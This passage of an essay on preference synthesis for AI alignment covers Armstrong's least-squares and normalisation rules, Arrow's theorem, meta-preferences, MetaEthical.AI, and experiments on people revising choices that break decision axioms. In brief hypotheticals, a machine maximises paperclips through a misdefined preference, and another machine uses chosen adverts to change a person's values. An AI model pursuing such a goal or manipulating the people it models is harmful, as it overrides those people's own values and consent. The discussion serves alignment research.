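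Armstrong discusses a third method in *Toy model piece #2*, which he calls mean-max normalisation. It sets each preference's average score to 0 and its best score to 1. If there are a hundred possible worlds, a preference for one world over all the others gives that world 1 and each of the others about −0.01. A preference against one world gives that world −99 and each of the others 1, so it has far more influence on the total. Armstrong finds this acceptable because following the second preference rules out only one world, whereas following the first would rule out all but one.

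That is a reasonable argument about how much each preference restricts the outcome, but it doesn't show how much the person cares about either of them. None of these methods can show that, because they use only the distribution of scores over the options. Their results therefore depend on which options are listed. If we add an unpaid internship that Ana would never take, scoring 0 for interest and −10 for pay, the range of the pay scores doubles. Research then beats the corporate post by 1 to 0.5 under range normalisation.

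Armstrong's least-squares rule avoids this step because the strengths it uses are already on one scale. If Ana can't report them that way, the builder still has to normalise them.

### Arrow's theorem within one person

It may seem that a better rule would avoid all these difficulties. A famous result in the theory of voting limits what we can hope for. Kenneth Arrow considered rules that turn the voters' rankings of three or more options into a single ranking for the group. He proved that no rule can meet all of these conditions:

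- it produces a complete and transitive ranking whatever the voters' rankings are;
- if every voter prefers x to y, so does the group;
- the group's ranking of x and y depends only on how each voter ranks those two;
- no single voter always gets his or her way.

In 1986 Ian Steedman and Ulrich Krause applied the theorem to individuals by treating each respect in which a person compares her options as a voter. Suppose Ana ranks the posts in three respects.

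| Respect | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest | Research | Teaching | Corporate |
| Security | Teaching | Corporate | Research |
| Pay | Corporate | Research | Teaching |

Each row is consistent. But if she compares the posts two at a time and chooses the one that is better in more respects, research beats teaching on interest and pay, teaching beats the corporate post on interest and security, and the corporate post beats research on security and pay. This is the cycle in her original answers. We don't know that she reached them this way, since the only reason she gave was salary, but the example shows that a cycle can arise without muddled thinking.

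The theorem applies to her only if she has at least three options and at least two respects, and the rule must handle any combination of rankings. Sometimes the respects are related closely enough to rule out the combinations that cause problems. The textbook chapter *Aggregation* discusses the best-known case, single-peaked preferences. Suppose we can arrange the posts along a line, say from the least to the most practical, so that each respect has a highest-ranked point and ranks posts lower the further they are from it on either side. Majority voting among an odd number of respects then produces no cycles. The builder could also accept an incomplete ranking, or let one respect decide everything, as someone who always puts her family first might.

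The theorem also assumes that the rule uses only rankings. If we know the strengths of the preferences, we can add them up instead. Suppose Ana scores research, teaching and the corporate post 9, 5 and 1 for interest; 3, 5 and 4 for security; and 2, 1 and 4 for pay. These scores give the same three rankings as before, but the totals are 14 for research, 11 for teaching and 9 for the corporate post, so there is no cycle.

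This works only if a point for pay is worth the same as a point for interest. If we multiply the pay scores by 5, their order and relative sizes stay the same, but the corporate post wins with 25 points, against 22 for research and 15 for teaching. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that the impossibility returns when each voter's strengths have their own arbitrary scale. Normalising the scores gives them a common scale but breaks the third condition, which is how the unpaid internship could change the order of research and the corporate post.

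Least squares breaks the third condition too. When we raised the strength of Ana's preference for research over teaching from 4 to 5, research moved above the corporate post, although her preference between those two hadn't changed. No rule can avoid this when preferences form a cycle, because a rule that followed her judgement on each pair separately would reproduce the cycle.

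## Letting meta-preferences change the result

The calculation so far has left out Ana's wish that salary did not influence her. In Armstrong's 2019 procedure, a meta-preference like this raises or lowers the weights of the preferences it is about, but doesn't give utility to any outcome. The builder first combines the meta-preferences, then uses the result to adjust the weights of the preferences below them, and then solves for the utilities again.

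### Ana's second solution

The wish has a strength of 2, and the judgement it bears on, corporate over research, has a strength of 3. Subtracting leaves 1. With teaching at 0, the builder now minimises

4(4 − r)² + 2(2 + c)² + (1 − c + r)²,

and the solution is r = 3 and c = 0.

| Judgement | Strength before | Strength after | Gap in the new solution | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research over teaching | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
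| Teaching over corporate | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Corporate over research | 3 | 1 | −3 | 4 |

Research comes first, 3 ahead of the other two, and the corporate post drops from first to joint last. With Armstrong's weights, the consistent share of Ana's squared strengths rises from 24% to 62%. We shouldn't read much into the rise, because deleting the salary judgement would have raised the share to 100%.

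Subtracting 2 from 3 assumes that the two numbers are on the same scale, which nobody has checked. This hardly matters for first place, because the corporate post's lead was so narrow that a wish of strength 0.2 would have put research on top. It matters a great deal for second place, because teaching overtakes the corporate post only if the wish is stronger than 2. At a strength of 3, the salary judgement disappears, and the utilities are 6 for research, 2 for teaching and 0 for the corporate post.

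Ana's wish also changes the monastery's value, although the wish had nothing to do with monasteries. If the builder gives the monastery the average value of the three posts, as Armstrong's default does, its value falls from 1.36 to 1, yet it now ranks above the corporate post.

Subtracting from the weight may also misread Ana's wish. The weight appears twice in the formula, so cutting it from 3 to 1 has two effects. The corporate post is now meant to score only 1 more than research, and an error in that figure counts a third as much. Ana may have wanted only the second effect, because she still finds the extra money as attractive as she said but thinks it should count for less. If we keep the 3 inside the bracket and use 1 outside it, research gets 2.71, the corporate post 0.57 and teaching 0.

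Salary may also be hidden in her other judgements. She may have given her preference for teaching over the corporate post a strength of 2 partly because the corporate post pays more, and would have said 3 if she had ignored pay. With strengths of 4, 3 and 1, research comes out at 4.05, teaching at 1.32 and the corporate post at 0. This is a good reason to separate composite judgements before applying any meta-preference.

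A wish not to have a preference can't reverse that preference, however strong the wish is. Armstrong's 2018 scheme distinguishes between wanting to be thin, wanting to be fat and not wanting to care about one's weight. The third attitude can reduce the desire to be thin to zero, but no further. Similarly, a wish of strength 5 would remove Ana's salary judgement without making her prefer badly paid jobs.

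Suppose Ana has a second meta-preference about money, with a strength of 1, that someone with ageing parents ought to care about pay. The same least-squares rule combines the two. If g is the net reduction, the builder minimises 2(2 − g)² + (1 + g)², which gives g = 1, the difference between the two strengths. Her preference for the corporate post over research then falls only from 3 to 2, and the utilities are 2.4 for research, 1.2 for the corporate post and 0 for teaching.

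### The sorting robot

*Full toy model for preference learning* applies the whole procedure to an invented robot that sorts rubes (red cubes) and bleggs (blue eggs) as they arrive on a conveyor belt. Armstrong imagines that sloppy training has left it with several overlapping preferences. For a single rube, they include:

- the rube bin over the blegg bin, with a weight of 20;
- the rube bin over the floor, with a weight of 12;
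- the floor over the blegg bin, with a weight of 12.

The first preference puts the two bins 20 apart, and the other two together put them 24 apart. Let the floor be 0, the rube bin x and the blegg bin −x. The sum to minimise is then 20(20 − 2x)² + 2·12(12 − x)², and the minimum is at

x = (20² + 12²) / (2·20 + 12) = 10.46.

The robot cares a little less about bleggs. Each of those weights is 3 lower, at 17, 9 and 9, so the same formula gives 8.60 for a blegg in the right bin.

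The robot also prefers a rube on the floor to one on the belt (weight 2), and it dislikes any object moving a step to the right, towards the exit (weight 1). For bleggs, the first preference would have a weight of 2 − 3, which is negative, so it doesn't exist. No comparison then links a blegg on the belt to a blegg anywhere else, so the averaging default applies. A blegg at the start of the belt is worth 2, and its value falls by 1 with each step until it reaches −2 outside the room. The common-sense values would start at 0 and end at −4.

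Armstrong now gives the robot two meta-preferences. The first, with a weight of 1, is that its preferences about rubes and bleggs should mirror each other. Full symmetry would require moving each weight by 1.5, but this meta-preference is only strong enough to move each by 1. The rube weights become 19, 11 and 11 and the blegg weights 18, 10 and 10, which give values of about 9.84 for rubes and 9.22 for bleggs. The gap between them shrinks from 1.86 to 0.62.

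The second meta-preference, with a weight of 2, is that only preferences involving the bins should matter. It reduces the weights of both belt preferences to zero, so the strange values disappear. A weight of 2 is enough because the belt preferences had weights of only 2 and 1. Armstrong points out that this may look surprising, because the belt terms themselves ranged from 2 to −4.44.

The result is welcome here, but the same rule could do a lot of damage in a person. The robot's meta-preference subtracts 2 from each belt preference, and it would subtract 2 from each of a hundred others if the robot had them. A man with a moderately strong wish to care only about serious things could lose every small pleasure he has, because none is strong enough to survive alone, even if together they make up most of what he enjoys. A builder could limit this by dividing the weight of a sweeping meta-preference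 among its targets, much as Armstrong averages the errors within a partial preference that covers many pairs.

### Preferences about the method

A synthesis meta-preference concerns the method of combining preferences. The robot's answers vary with the wording of the question, so each weight is an average with a standard deviation. The robot's third meta-preference is that the builder should subtract the standard deviation from each weight before combining the preferences. Standard deviations of 1 for the largest weight in each set and 2 for the others would fit Armstrong's result. The weights then become 18, 9 and 9 for rubes and 17, 8 and 8 for bleggs, which gives values of 9.00 and 8.40.

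Armstrong gives this meta-preference a weight w and the standard method a default weight d, then mixes the two utility functions in proportion to these weights. If w and d are equal, the values are halfway between the two sets, at 9.42 and 8.81. If d is much larger than w, the robot's view about the method has almost no effect.

The robot supplies w, but the builder has to choose d. For ordinary preferences, only the relative weights matter, and all of those come from the person. How much Ana can change the method used to interpret her therefore depends on d, a number she didn't provide and may never hear about. Armstrong hopes that such choices don't matter much, but that depends on how much the two methods disagree. They give nearly the same answer for the robot, but they might not for somebody who thinks her oldest conviction should outweigh all the others.

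### Identity preferences

An identity preference is about what kind of person one is or what one does oneself. Armstrong thinks identity preferences may be more fragile than preferences about the world and may need a different rule for combining them. His example adds a second robot. The first robot's sorting produces value U, and the second's produces U′. Before work starts, the first robot says that it doesn't matter which of them sorts an object, so its utility should be U + U′. During the work, its answers change. It puts its own sorting first until it has done at least as much as the other robot, and then it no longer minds who sorts.

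The following function has this pattern:

the smaller of 2U and U + U′.

Suppose the first robot has produced 4 points and the second 10. The function gives the smaller of 8 and 14, so another point from the first robot raises the result by 2, and another point from the second adds nothing. If the scores are reversed, the function gives the smaller of 20 and 14, so another point from either robot adds 1.

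Real answers would probably not switch so suddenly. Armstrong therefore uses a smoothed minimum, which in its usual form is

−(1/λ) · ln(e^(−λ·2U) + e^(−λ·(U + U′))).

The larger λ is, the closer this comes to the strict minimum. When the two robots are level, a small contribution by the first counts for 1.5 times its size, and a small contribution by the second counts for 0.5 times its size. These weights are halfway between those in the two cases.

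The robot's earlier and later answers now conflict, so the builder has to decide which to use. The robot may have a strong meta-preference for relying on its expected future answers, but wrongly expect those answers to treat the two robots equally. Armstrong would follow the meta-preference but correct the mistake, using the smoothed minimum because that is the answer the robot would actually give later.

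Ana's wish about salary could also be an identity preference. People often express meta-preferences as wishes about themselves, such as "I want to be more generous". If Ana wants to be someone who isn't swayed by money, she might be content to take the corporate post for its interesting colleagues and give the extra pay away. Reweighting would still count the wish against the post. We could tell the two readings apart by asking her whether she would mind taking the best-paid job if she had chosen it for some other reason.

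### An example from population ethics

Armstrong's most realistic example involves somebody who hasn't thought hard about which populations are better than others. She is vaguely drawn to total utilitarianism, which ranks worlds by the sum of everyone's wellbeing. She also likes equality and has in mind many examples of good and bad societies from history, novels and films. Her one relevant meta-preference is for simple theories.

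The AI system predicts how she would react to some well-known arguments. According to the mere addition argument, adding people whose lives are worth living doesn't make a world worse, and neither does then sharing wellbeing more equally, provided the total rises. Repeating these steps leads to the repugnant conclusion, that an enormous population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one with excellent lives. The very repugnant conclusion is that this holds even if the enormous population also includes many people in torment. Armstrong assumes that she accepts the logic of mere addition but recoils from both conclusions.

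Her liking for simple theories gives some support to the theory that the mere addition argument favours. Armstrong limits this support according to how total utilitarianism compares with equality in her own weights, because he thinks that the argument persuades her total-utilitarian side only. Suppose, with invented weights, that total utilitarianism has 4, equality 2, her examples 5 and simplicity 3. Two thirds of the simplicity weight then goes to total utilitarianism, and her utility function is

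6 × total wellbeing + 2 × equality + 5 × the fit to her examples.

None of the three terms is negligible, so a machine maximising the function would favour worlds that do well on all of them over worlds that maximise one and sacrifice the others. It would accept a little more inequality for a large gain in total wellbeing. Armstrong is very reluctant to drop a preference entirely, because he thinks a weak preference does little harm and most imagined AI catastrophes come from goals that are too simple.

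He is open about how much of the result depends on his own choices. He tested the mere addition argument separately on her preference for total wellbeing and her preference for equality. If he had tested it on the two combined, the argument would have failed and total utilitarianism would have gained nothing. He tested them separately because the argument sounds persuasive even to people whose combined preferences should lead them to reject it. This is a reasonable guess about psychology, but it makes her utility function depend partly on which arguments sound persuasive.

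The terms also need a common scale. Armstrong scales each term by the difference between the highest and lowest values the person could achieve for it if she tried. A commenter objected that two people with the same values would get different utility functions if one was more capable. Armstrong called the method better than the alternatives he knew.

Another commenter doubted that keeping every preference is safe. Suppose a thousand weak preferences go into the sum, and one of them is misdefined so that it can reach a value of a million if the world is filled with paperclips. A machine maximizing the sum will make paperclips, so it is only as friendly as its least friendly part. Armstrong agreed, and thought a smoothed minimum would be better than a sum. That would stop one preference from dominating the result, since a huge score on one can't make up for a low score on another. But a preference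 that nobody can satisfy would then take priority over everything else.

### Why the levels need an order

In all these cases each meta-preference is about something below it, so the builder can settle the weights at the top first and work down to the ordinary preferences in a single pass. Without an order, a weight could depend on itself. Meta-preferences about the method have their own order, in which the highest determines how to combine those at the next level down.

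The meta-preference "simple values should count more" is itself a simple value. If it starts with a weight of 2 and adds its own weight to every simple value, including itself, its weight must satisfy w = 2 + w, which is impossible. A program that kept updating the weight would get 2, 4, 6 and so on forever. If "simple values should count less" also starts at 2 and subtracts its weight in the same way, its weight must satisfy w = 2 − w. The solution is w = 1, but a program that started at 2 and kept updating would alternate between 2 and 0 forever.

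Putting such a value one level above the values it applies to removes the difficulty, because it then no longer applies to itself. However, Ana's statements don't come with levels, and some can't be assigned one. She might wish to care less about her parents' opinion, and also think she should trust only the wishes about herself that her parents would approve of. Each of these applies to the other, so each would have to be a level above the other, which is impossible.

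Armstrong's 2018 scheme handled such cases without assigning levels. Every value has a weight from 0 to 100 and an endorsement, from −1 to 1, of each other value. The builder puts the values in some order and adjusts each in turn, using only the endorsements of the values before it and never letting a weight fall below zero. The builder repeats this for every possible order and averages the results. Suppose Ana's two wishes about her parents each have a weight of 2 and fully oppose each other, with endorsements of −1. Whichever comes first keeps its weight of 2 and reduces the other to 0, so each averages 1 over the two orders.

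Averaging over every order always produces an answer, but it weakens ordinary meta-preferences. Ana's wish about salary comes before the salary judgement in only half of the orders. The judgement falls from 3 to 1 in those orders and stays at 3 in the others, so it averages 2. The later procedure gives the wish its full effect, which seems closer to what she meant. Averaging over every order is also impractical for a long list, since twenty values have more than two quintillion orders, but a random sample of orders would give a good estimate.

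A commenter on the 2018 scheme suggested another method, which repeats every value at every level and uses each level to judge only the one below it. The builder would keep adding levels and see where the weights settled. The commenter noted that the weights might instead alternate between odd and even levels, as in the second example about simplicity.

Armstrong's 2019 procedure excludes one kind of self-reference by restricting what a meta-preference can be about. It allows "Simple preferences should get extra weight", which the builder can apply before there is a utility function, but not "The utility function should be simple", which nobody can check until the function is built. The drawback is that some strong preferences about the whole function are lost. Armstrong thinks some people would find even a function that is 99.99% total utilitarianism and 0.01% something else much worse than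 the pure theory, and a weighted sum can't represent that. He would loosen the rule if someone found a method that always reached an answer and didn't let a preference increase its own weight.

The most common paradox of this kind comes from not wanting to be told what to do. If a machine worked out their values and told them the result, many people would insist that their values were something else. If a person would object equally to every possible result, the builder may as well ignore the objection, because it doesn't help him choose between them. If she would object to some results more than others, he can treat the difference as one more preference. Armstrong wasn't sure that this solved the problem, and in 2019 he still listed self-reference among the limits of his method.

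### Conditional meta-preferences

Armstrong thinks most meta-preferences are conditional. For example, people would like to abandon a cause if pursuing it led to disasters. Some conditions are less admirable. A person may want to keep believing something whatever the evidence, but want to stop if most of her friends do.

Whether a preference is conditional often depends on how we describe it. While a person finds chocolate delicious, "I love chocolate" and "I love delicious things" both imply that she loves chocolate. If her tastes change and she no longer finds it delicious, only the first still implies this, so the builder needs to know which preference she held.

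A person may wish to believe whatever sounds convincing, which could let long arguments back into the process. Armstrong suggests that this wish might cancel itself out, because many incompatible theories can sound convincing. That seems optimistic, since the person will hear only some of them, and whoever chooses which ones has a great influence on her. Armstrong would also give a conditional meta-preference more weight if it fits a consistent picture of who the person is or wants to be, and less if it looks improvised.

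Conditions can also be useful, because a person may have a settled way of resolving a conflict that appears only when someone points the conflict out. The builder could show Ana her cycle, ask what she makes of it, and compare her answer with predictions of what she would say if it were presented differently, as with the monastery. If she drops the salary judgement in nearly every case, that is strong evidence of how she would resolve the conflict.

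The builder could also ask her directly whether salary should affect her choice. Armstrong recommends asking about particular influences instead of asking her to list everything that should matter, because people can think of only a few considerations at once. Her answer is still weighted in the calculation, and her reasoned verdict dominates only if she places great weight on reasoning. Armstrong defends this by pointing out that people don't always change their minds when they can't find the flaw in an argument, and that we wouldn't want them to, particularly if they aren't skilled at finding flaws.

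### Whether a higher level has more authority

In *Learning (meta-)preferences*, a post from 2016 or earlier, Armstrong assumed that higher-order preferences take precedence over all lower ones, rather than weighting them as he does elsewhere. He modelled a person's reward function as her revealed preferences corrected for bias, and counted something as a bias only if she regarded it as one at some higher level. He recognised that weighting might be better, since someone might want to avoid procrastination but not if doing so greatly reduced their imagination. However, he didn't know how to set the weights.

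Even under that assumption, the highest-level preference can support the lowest-level one. Most people think their choice between two things shouldn't depend on what else is available, which is a second-order preference. The philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser supposedly broke this rule by choosing apple pie over blueberry, then switching to blueberry when he heard there was also cherry. A guest who takes the second-largest slice of cake to avoid looking greedy breaks it too, because her choice depends on the other slices, but most of us would excuse her. That third-order preference restores her first-order choice against the second-order rule. Armstrong stopped at three levels of meta-preference because he feared that an unlimited series might not converge.

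Philosophers had encountered the same series. Frankfurt sides with the unwilling addict's wish not to crave the drug, because she identifies with that desire. But if a craving counts as hers only when she endorses it with a second-order desire, she would seem to need a third-order desire to endorse the second, and so on. Frankfurt replied that a person can end the series by committing herself decisively to one of her desires, which makes questions about higher levels pointless.

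Gary Watson objected in 1975 that this doesn't explain where the authority comes from. A desire about a desire is just another desire, so adding it to a conflict only adds another competing desire. Someone can be as much of a wanton about her second-order desires as Frankfurt's wanton is about drugs. Watson thought the important difference was between what a person merely wants and what she judges to be good, and that these judgements are usually about ways of living and acting rather than about her own desires.

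In a later answer, Armstrong accepts Watson's objection but draws a different conclusion from it. If a higher-order desire is one more contender, its influence should depend on its strength. A vague wish to live up to some formal standard of behaviour needn't overrule a strong love for a particular person, or empathy for an enemy. Someone who believes that higher levels should count for more can express this in a synthesis meta-preference, which gives those levels more weight for her without imposing that weighting on everyone.

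Both rules have cases that count against them. A man brought up to think that grief is weakness might faintly wish he didn't miss his late wife. If higher levels always win, the builder deletes his grief from the function. Frankfurt's unwilling addict might have a craving with a weight of 9, a wish not to have it with a weight of 5, and a desire for health with a weight of 3. If weight decides, the craving falls to 4 and still outweighs her desire for health, so a machine acting on the function would bring her the drug, even though the craving's strength is what she objects to.

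The second case shows that a weight can't simply be how strong a desire feels, though it doesn't refute Armstrong's rule. The weight has to be closer to how much the person, thinking clearly, would give up for the thing desired. If an addict would give up almost anything to be rid of the craving, that wish then has a weight much higher than 5. Defining weights this way includes some of what Watson meant by judging a thing good, but it makes them harder to measure. I would still rather a builder used weights than a rule that higher levels always win, because a mistaken weight can be corrected by degrees, whereas under that rule even a faint scruple overrides any desire below it.

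The default method stops the regress in Armstrong's procedure. Philosophers who ask how to act under uncertainty about moral principles face a similar regress, since a rule for handling the uncertainty may itself be uncertain. One response is that at least one norm applies to everybody, whatever they believe. In the same way, the default method applies to Ana whether or not she has heard of it, and her meta-preferences can only modify it.

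*Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) also argues that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong first-order one. This isn't independent support, since Armstrong is one of the paper's four authors. The paper adds an argument about idealised preferences, the ones a person would supposedly have with full information, plenty of time and no pressure. Those requirements are themselves meta-preferences, and not everyone shares them. Some people feel that their true preferences come out in the more emotional parts of their lives. A builder who corrects Ana's answers by asking what she would say after calm reflection is therefore assuming that calm reflection reveals her true preferences, when her own meta-preferences should help to decide whether it does.

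Franklin and colleagues also separate the preferences a person wants to have from the ways she is willing to acquire them. Ana might be glad to care less about salary and still object to a machine using carefully chosen adverts to make her care less. Lowering a weight in her utility function doesn't change Ana herself, but a machine that acts on the function could try to change her, so the function needs to include her objections to particular methods.

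### MetaEthical.AI

June Ku's MetaEthical.AI gives higher-order preferences a larger role. *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* introduces it as a goal for an AI system, written out in full as computer code. The proposal assumes that the system has unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world and the brains in it. The system first looks for the decision algorithm that best matches how a person's brain works, favouring algorithms that compress the brain's behaviour well and represent the person as reasonably coherent and rational. It then works out what the symbols in that algorithm refer to, starting from sense data.

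The algorithm includes higher-order utility functions, which govern decisions about what to value and how to decide. According to *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, a person's rational utility function is the one she would reach by making these decisions better, without unrelated distortions of her values. To find it, the system simulates every way she might continue from now and combines the resulting utility functions. A continuation gets more weight if it is likely, satisfies her own higher-order criteria well and leaves her recognisably herself.

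Ana might spend a quiet month deciding how much money should matter to her in one continuation, and spend that month surrounded by luxury advertising in another. The first would count for more if it followed her criteria more closely. Armstrong's procedure subtracts 2 from 3. Ku's uses what Ana would value if she acted on the wish, so the wish could have a larger or smaller effect than in Armstrong's.

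A commenter asked how the system could tell a distortion from a taste, since one person's bias may be another's preference. Ku answered that a distortion is any change in values that doesn't come from satisfying the person's higher-order criteria, such as one caused by noise or mere association. A criterion that loses to other criteria is an outweighed reason, not a distortion. The definition is clear, but it assumes that higher-order criteria have the authority Watson questioned. Another commenter noticed that the first version ranked outcomes but gave no way to compare a middling outcome with a gamble between the best and the worst. Ku agreed that the functions would have to cover gambles.

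Nobody could run the code on a real brain. Ku thought it was all computable except for one measure of complexity, which an approximation could replace, but expected the running time to be astronomical. About 42% of its procedures had automated tests at that stage, mostly the easier ones. The code is useful as a precise version of a position that Armstrong leaves partly in words, and Ku suggested that people who disagreed with one component could replace it and keep the rest.

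A commenter on *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong* raised a difficulty that affects both proposals. People's fundamental norms seem to leave their moral views largely undetermined, and much of the rest comes from their surroundings, including the status competition they are in. Those surroundings may also make some people want to freeze their views against further reflection. If Ana's friends look down on people who work for money, her wish about salary may come more from them than from her. Armstrong's procedure would still subtract the full 2, and Ku's would still treat the wish as one of her criteria, unless another of her criteria counted against it.

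## Whether people accept having their choices corrected

Any method of breaking Ana's cycle overrules something she said. Least squares reversed one of her judgements before her wish about salary took effect and a different one afterwards. A builder who overrules her assumes that she would rather have consistent preferences than the ones she reported. Unless that wish for consistency is one of her own synthesis meta-preferences, the builder is imposing a standard on her.

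Leonard Savage, a founder of expected utility theory, noticed that two of his own choices broke his axioms. He changed one of them and wrote that he had "corrected an error". Economists and psychologists have since tested whether other people would do the same.

### Arguments for and against an axiom

Savage made his mistake on a problem devised by the economist Maurice Allais. In a common version, a person first chooses between $1 million for certain and a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. She then chooses between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. Many people take the certain $1 million in the first choice and the 10% chance of $5 million in the second.

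Together these choices violate independence. In each case there is an 89% chance that her choice makes no difference, because she gets $1 million either way in the first and nothing either way in the second. In the remaining 11%, both cases offer the same alternatives, $1 million for certain or a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million. Savage thought the 89% shouldn't affect her choice. But someone might say that ending up with nothing is far worse when she could have been sure of a million.

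In 1968 Kenneth MacCrimmon had business executives make some choices and read arguments on both sides, then discussed axioms like this one with them for about half an hour. Most of their choices agreed with the axioms either at the start or after the discussion, but later researchers worried that he had unintentionally talked them into agreeing. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky avoided conversation by giving people written arguments for and against the choices they had made, and few changed their minds. As Herweg, Hippel and colleagues point out in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026), Slovic and Tversky had only 29 subjects, and the choices were hypothetical. But Humphrey and Kruse repeated the test to modern standards in 2024 and 2025, and their participants also often kept the choices that broke the axiom.

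In Slovic and Tversky's second experiment, people read the arguments for and against independence before choosing. They rated the argument against it as more compelling, but in the Allais problem most of them then chose as independence requires. Someone building a utility function for these people would have mispredicted their choices by asking which argument they found better.

### Reconsidering retirement choices

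In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical choices about investing for retirement, without presenting any arguments. Each outcome was an amount to spend every year from age 65. The students saw the same investments in seven formats. For example, one screen showed a gamble in two stages, and another showed the same gamble with the final chances already worked out. Some students picked the safer investment on one screen and the riskier one on the other.

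The researchers then showed students their two choices side by side and asked whether it made sense to choose differently. Students could change one choice, both or neither. If a student's choices formed a cycle, the researchers asked whether she wanted to rank the options, and she could tick a box to decline.

The 237 students who came back two to four weeks later went through the whole procedure twice. They made their choices consistent in 46.0% of the conflicts between formats and ranked the options in 72.9% of the cycles. From the start of the first session to the end of the second, conflicts between formats fell from 22.4% of the possible number to 8.4%, and cycles fell from 38.1% to 5.3%. Some of the improvement wore off between sessions, as the rate of conflicts rose from 11.0% at the end of the first to 15.1% at the start of the second.

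The students broke one principle about as often at the end (14.2% of the time) as at the start (13.9%). It requires an investor to make the same choice at 50 whether or not she turned down a safe investment at 35 to reach it. This principle is close to Decision-Tree Separability, the assumption behind Gustafsson's money pumps, which requires Ana to ignore offers she can no longer take. A minority of the students seem to have thought such offers matter, although Benjamin and his coauthors couldn't explain the pattern with a simple theory of regret or disappointment. The students who broke the principle became more cautious about as often as they became bolder.

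The students refused to rank the options in 160 of 591 cycles. They endorsed the cycle as real in 20% of those refusals, or about 5% of all cycles. They gave "I don't know which option I prefer" as the reason more than twice as often as they endorsed the cycle. Some may just have been tired, but the answer also fits someone whose preferences have a gap. Ana might say the same about her three posts. Her cycle would then be a poor attempt to fill a gap, and the builder should treat the posts more like the monastery.

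When students revised a choice, they said 45.7% of the time that they had made a mistake the first time, and 38.4% of the time that answering all these questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues count both answers as support for the axioms, arguing that students who gave the second answer had come to understand their preferences better. Taken literally, though, that answer means their preferences had changed.

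### Choosing the rules first

Slovic and Tversky had asked people about particular choices, but Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked about the axioms directly and paid people according to their answers. They showed 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, a series of rules illustrated with coloured circles. For each rule, participants decided whether to let it make a later choice for them or to make that choice themselves. Under the transitivity rule, for example, someone who picked A over B and B over C would automatically get A rather than C.

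Between 82% and 90% of the subjects adopted each of six standard axioms as a rule they wanted to follow. The researchers then had them choose between gambles picked because they often lead people to break the axioms. Wanting to follow an axiom evidently didn't help subjects follow it. They broke axioms they had adopted 30% of the time and axioms they hadn't adopted 24% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance.

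When someone's choices had broken a rule she had adopted, the researchers showed her the rule and the choices together. She could change her choices, give up the rule, do both or do nothing.

| Rule | Violations | Changed the choices | Gave up the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency: choose the same way every time | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Irrelevant alternatives: if you choose A from A, B and C, choose it from A and B | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
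| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Branch independence: ignore a part that two gambles share | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Dominance: take the gamble with the better chance of beating any given sum | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |

(In the remaining cases, people did both or made changes that still broke the rule.)

People rarely gave up an axiom, but they left more than a third of the conflicts between their axioms and their choices unresolved. Dominance was the most popular axiom at the start, yet people were least willing to change their choices to satisfy it. Nielsen and Rehbeck suspect that some people had grown tired of revising. People left 31% of conflicts unresolved at their first opportunity to revise and 40% at their last, although this difference could also be due to chance.

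In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed these results. The original test treated all violations as independent, although many came from the same people. Nielsen and Rehbeck had also offered people the opposite of each axiom, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, choose C over A", to see how often they would follow any rule. After allowing for the repeated observations, Bayle and colleagues found that people were significantly more willing to change their choices for the axiom than for its opposite only for transitivity and irrelevant alternatives.

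This is weak evidence about some of the other axioms, because only seven violations of the opposite of consistency were available for comparison, and eight for branch independence. The evidence on independence is much better, because Nielsen and Rehbeck had also tested it online with 500 people. Participants changed their choices in 31% of the cases where they had broken independence and in the same share of the cases where they had broken its opposite. Bayle and colleagues conclude that people who violate independence are mostly rejecting it, though they also suggest that the axiom may be too complicated for people to see when they have broken it. Someone building a utility function should respect a rejection but could clear up a misunderstanding.

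Bayle and colleagues then ran a new online experiment on irrelevant alternatives with 451 Americans. 78% adopted the rule and 51% adopted its opposite, so at least 29% adopted both. People who had adopted the rule and broken it corrected an average of 21% of their violations, compared with 7% for the opposite rule. The difference was in the same direction as in Nielsen and Rehbeck's result, but most people left their choices as they were.

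### Inconsistencies that people have a reason for

Herweg and colleagues thought that the earlier design made the axioms look too attractive, because it set them beside absurd rules and gave people no reason to break them. Their version offered only four standard axioms, called "choice assistants", and displayed the gambles so that people could see what they might regret. In one problem, a single draw decides the result of both gambles.

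| Chance of the draw | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First gamble | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second gamble | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

The first gamble dominates the second because each gives a 20% chance of €30, but the first gives a 42% chance of €9 and the second only 38%. But someone who takes the first gamble has a 20% chance of getting nothing and seeing that the second would have paid €30. In an earlier experiment with prizes of £10 and £3 instead, 42% of 90 people chose the dominated gamble.

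Every subject could revise their choices and their view of the axiom, whether or not the two conflicted. Herweg and colleagues called a violation a mistake if the subject corrected it and ended up endorsing the axiom, and intentional if the subject kept it and ended up not endorsing the axiom. Nearly 70% of the violations they could classify were intentional. They could classify about half of the subjects. Of these, 24% never violated an axiom, 24% made only mistakes and 52% intentionally violated at least one axiom.

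These figures leave out everyone who kept both the axiom and the violation, and a single deliberate violation was enough to put someone in the 52%. Still, intentional violations outnumbered mistakes for every axiom except dominance. This was true even of transitivity, which people in the other experiments had mostly wanted to obey, probably because Herweg and colleagues chose gambles that gave people a motive for choosing in a circle. Ana has a motive too, the salary, so her cycle is more like theirs than like a student's slip between two screens, and a builder shouldn't count on her to call it a mistake.

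### Pressure from the experimenter

A person who revises her choices may have a meta-preference for consistency, but she may also have guessed what the experimenter wanted or felt embarrassed. Most of these researchers took precautions against those last two possibilities.

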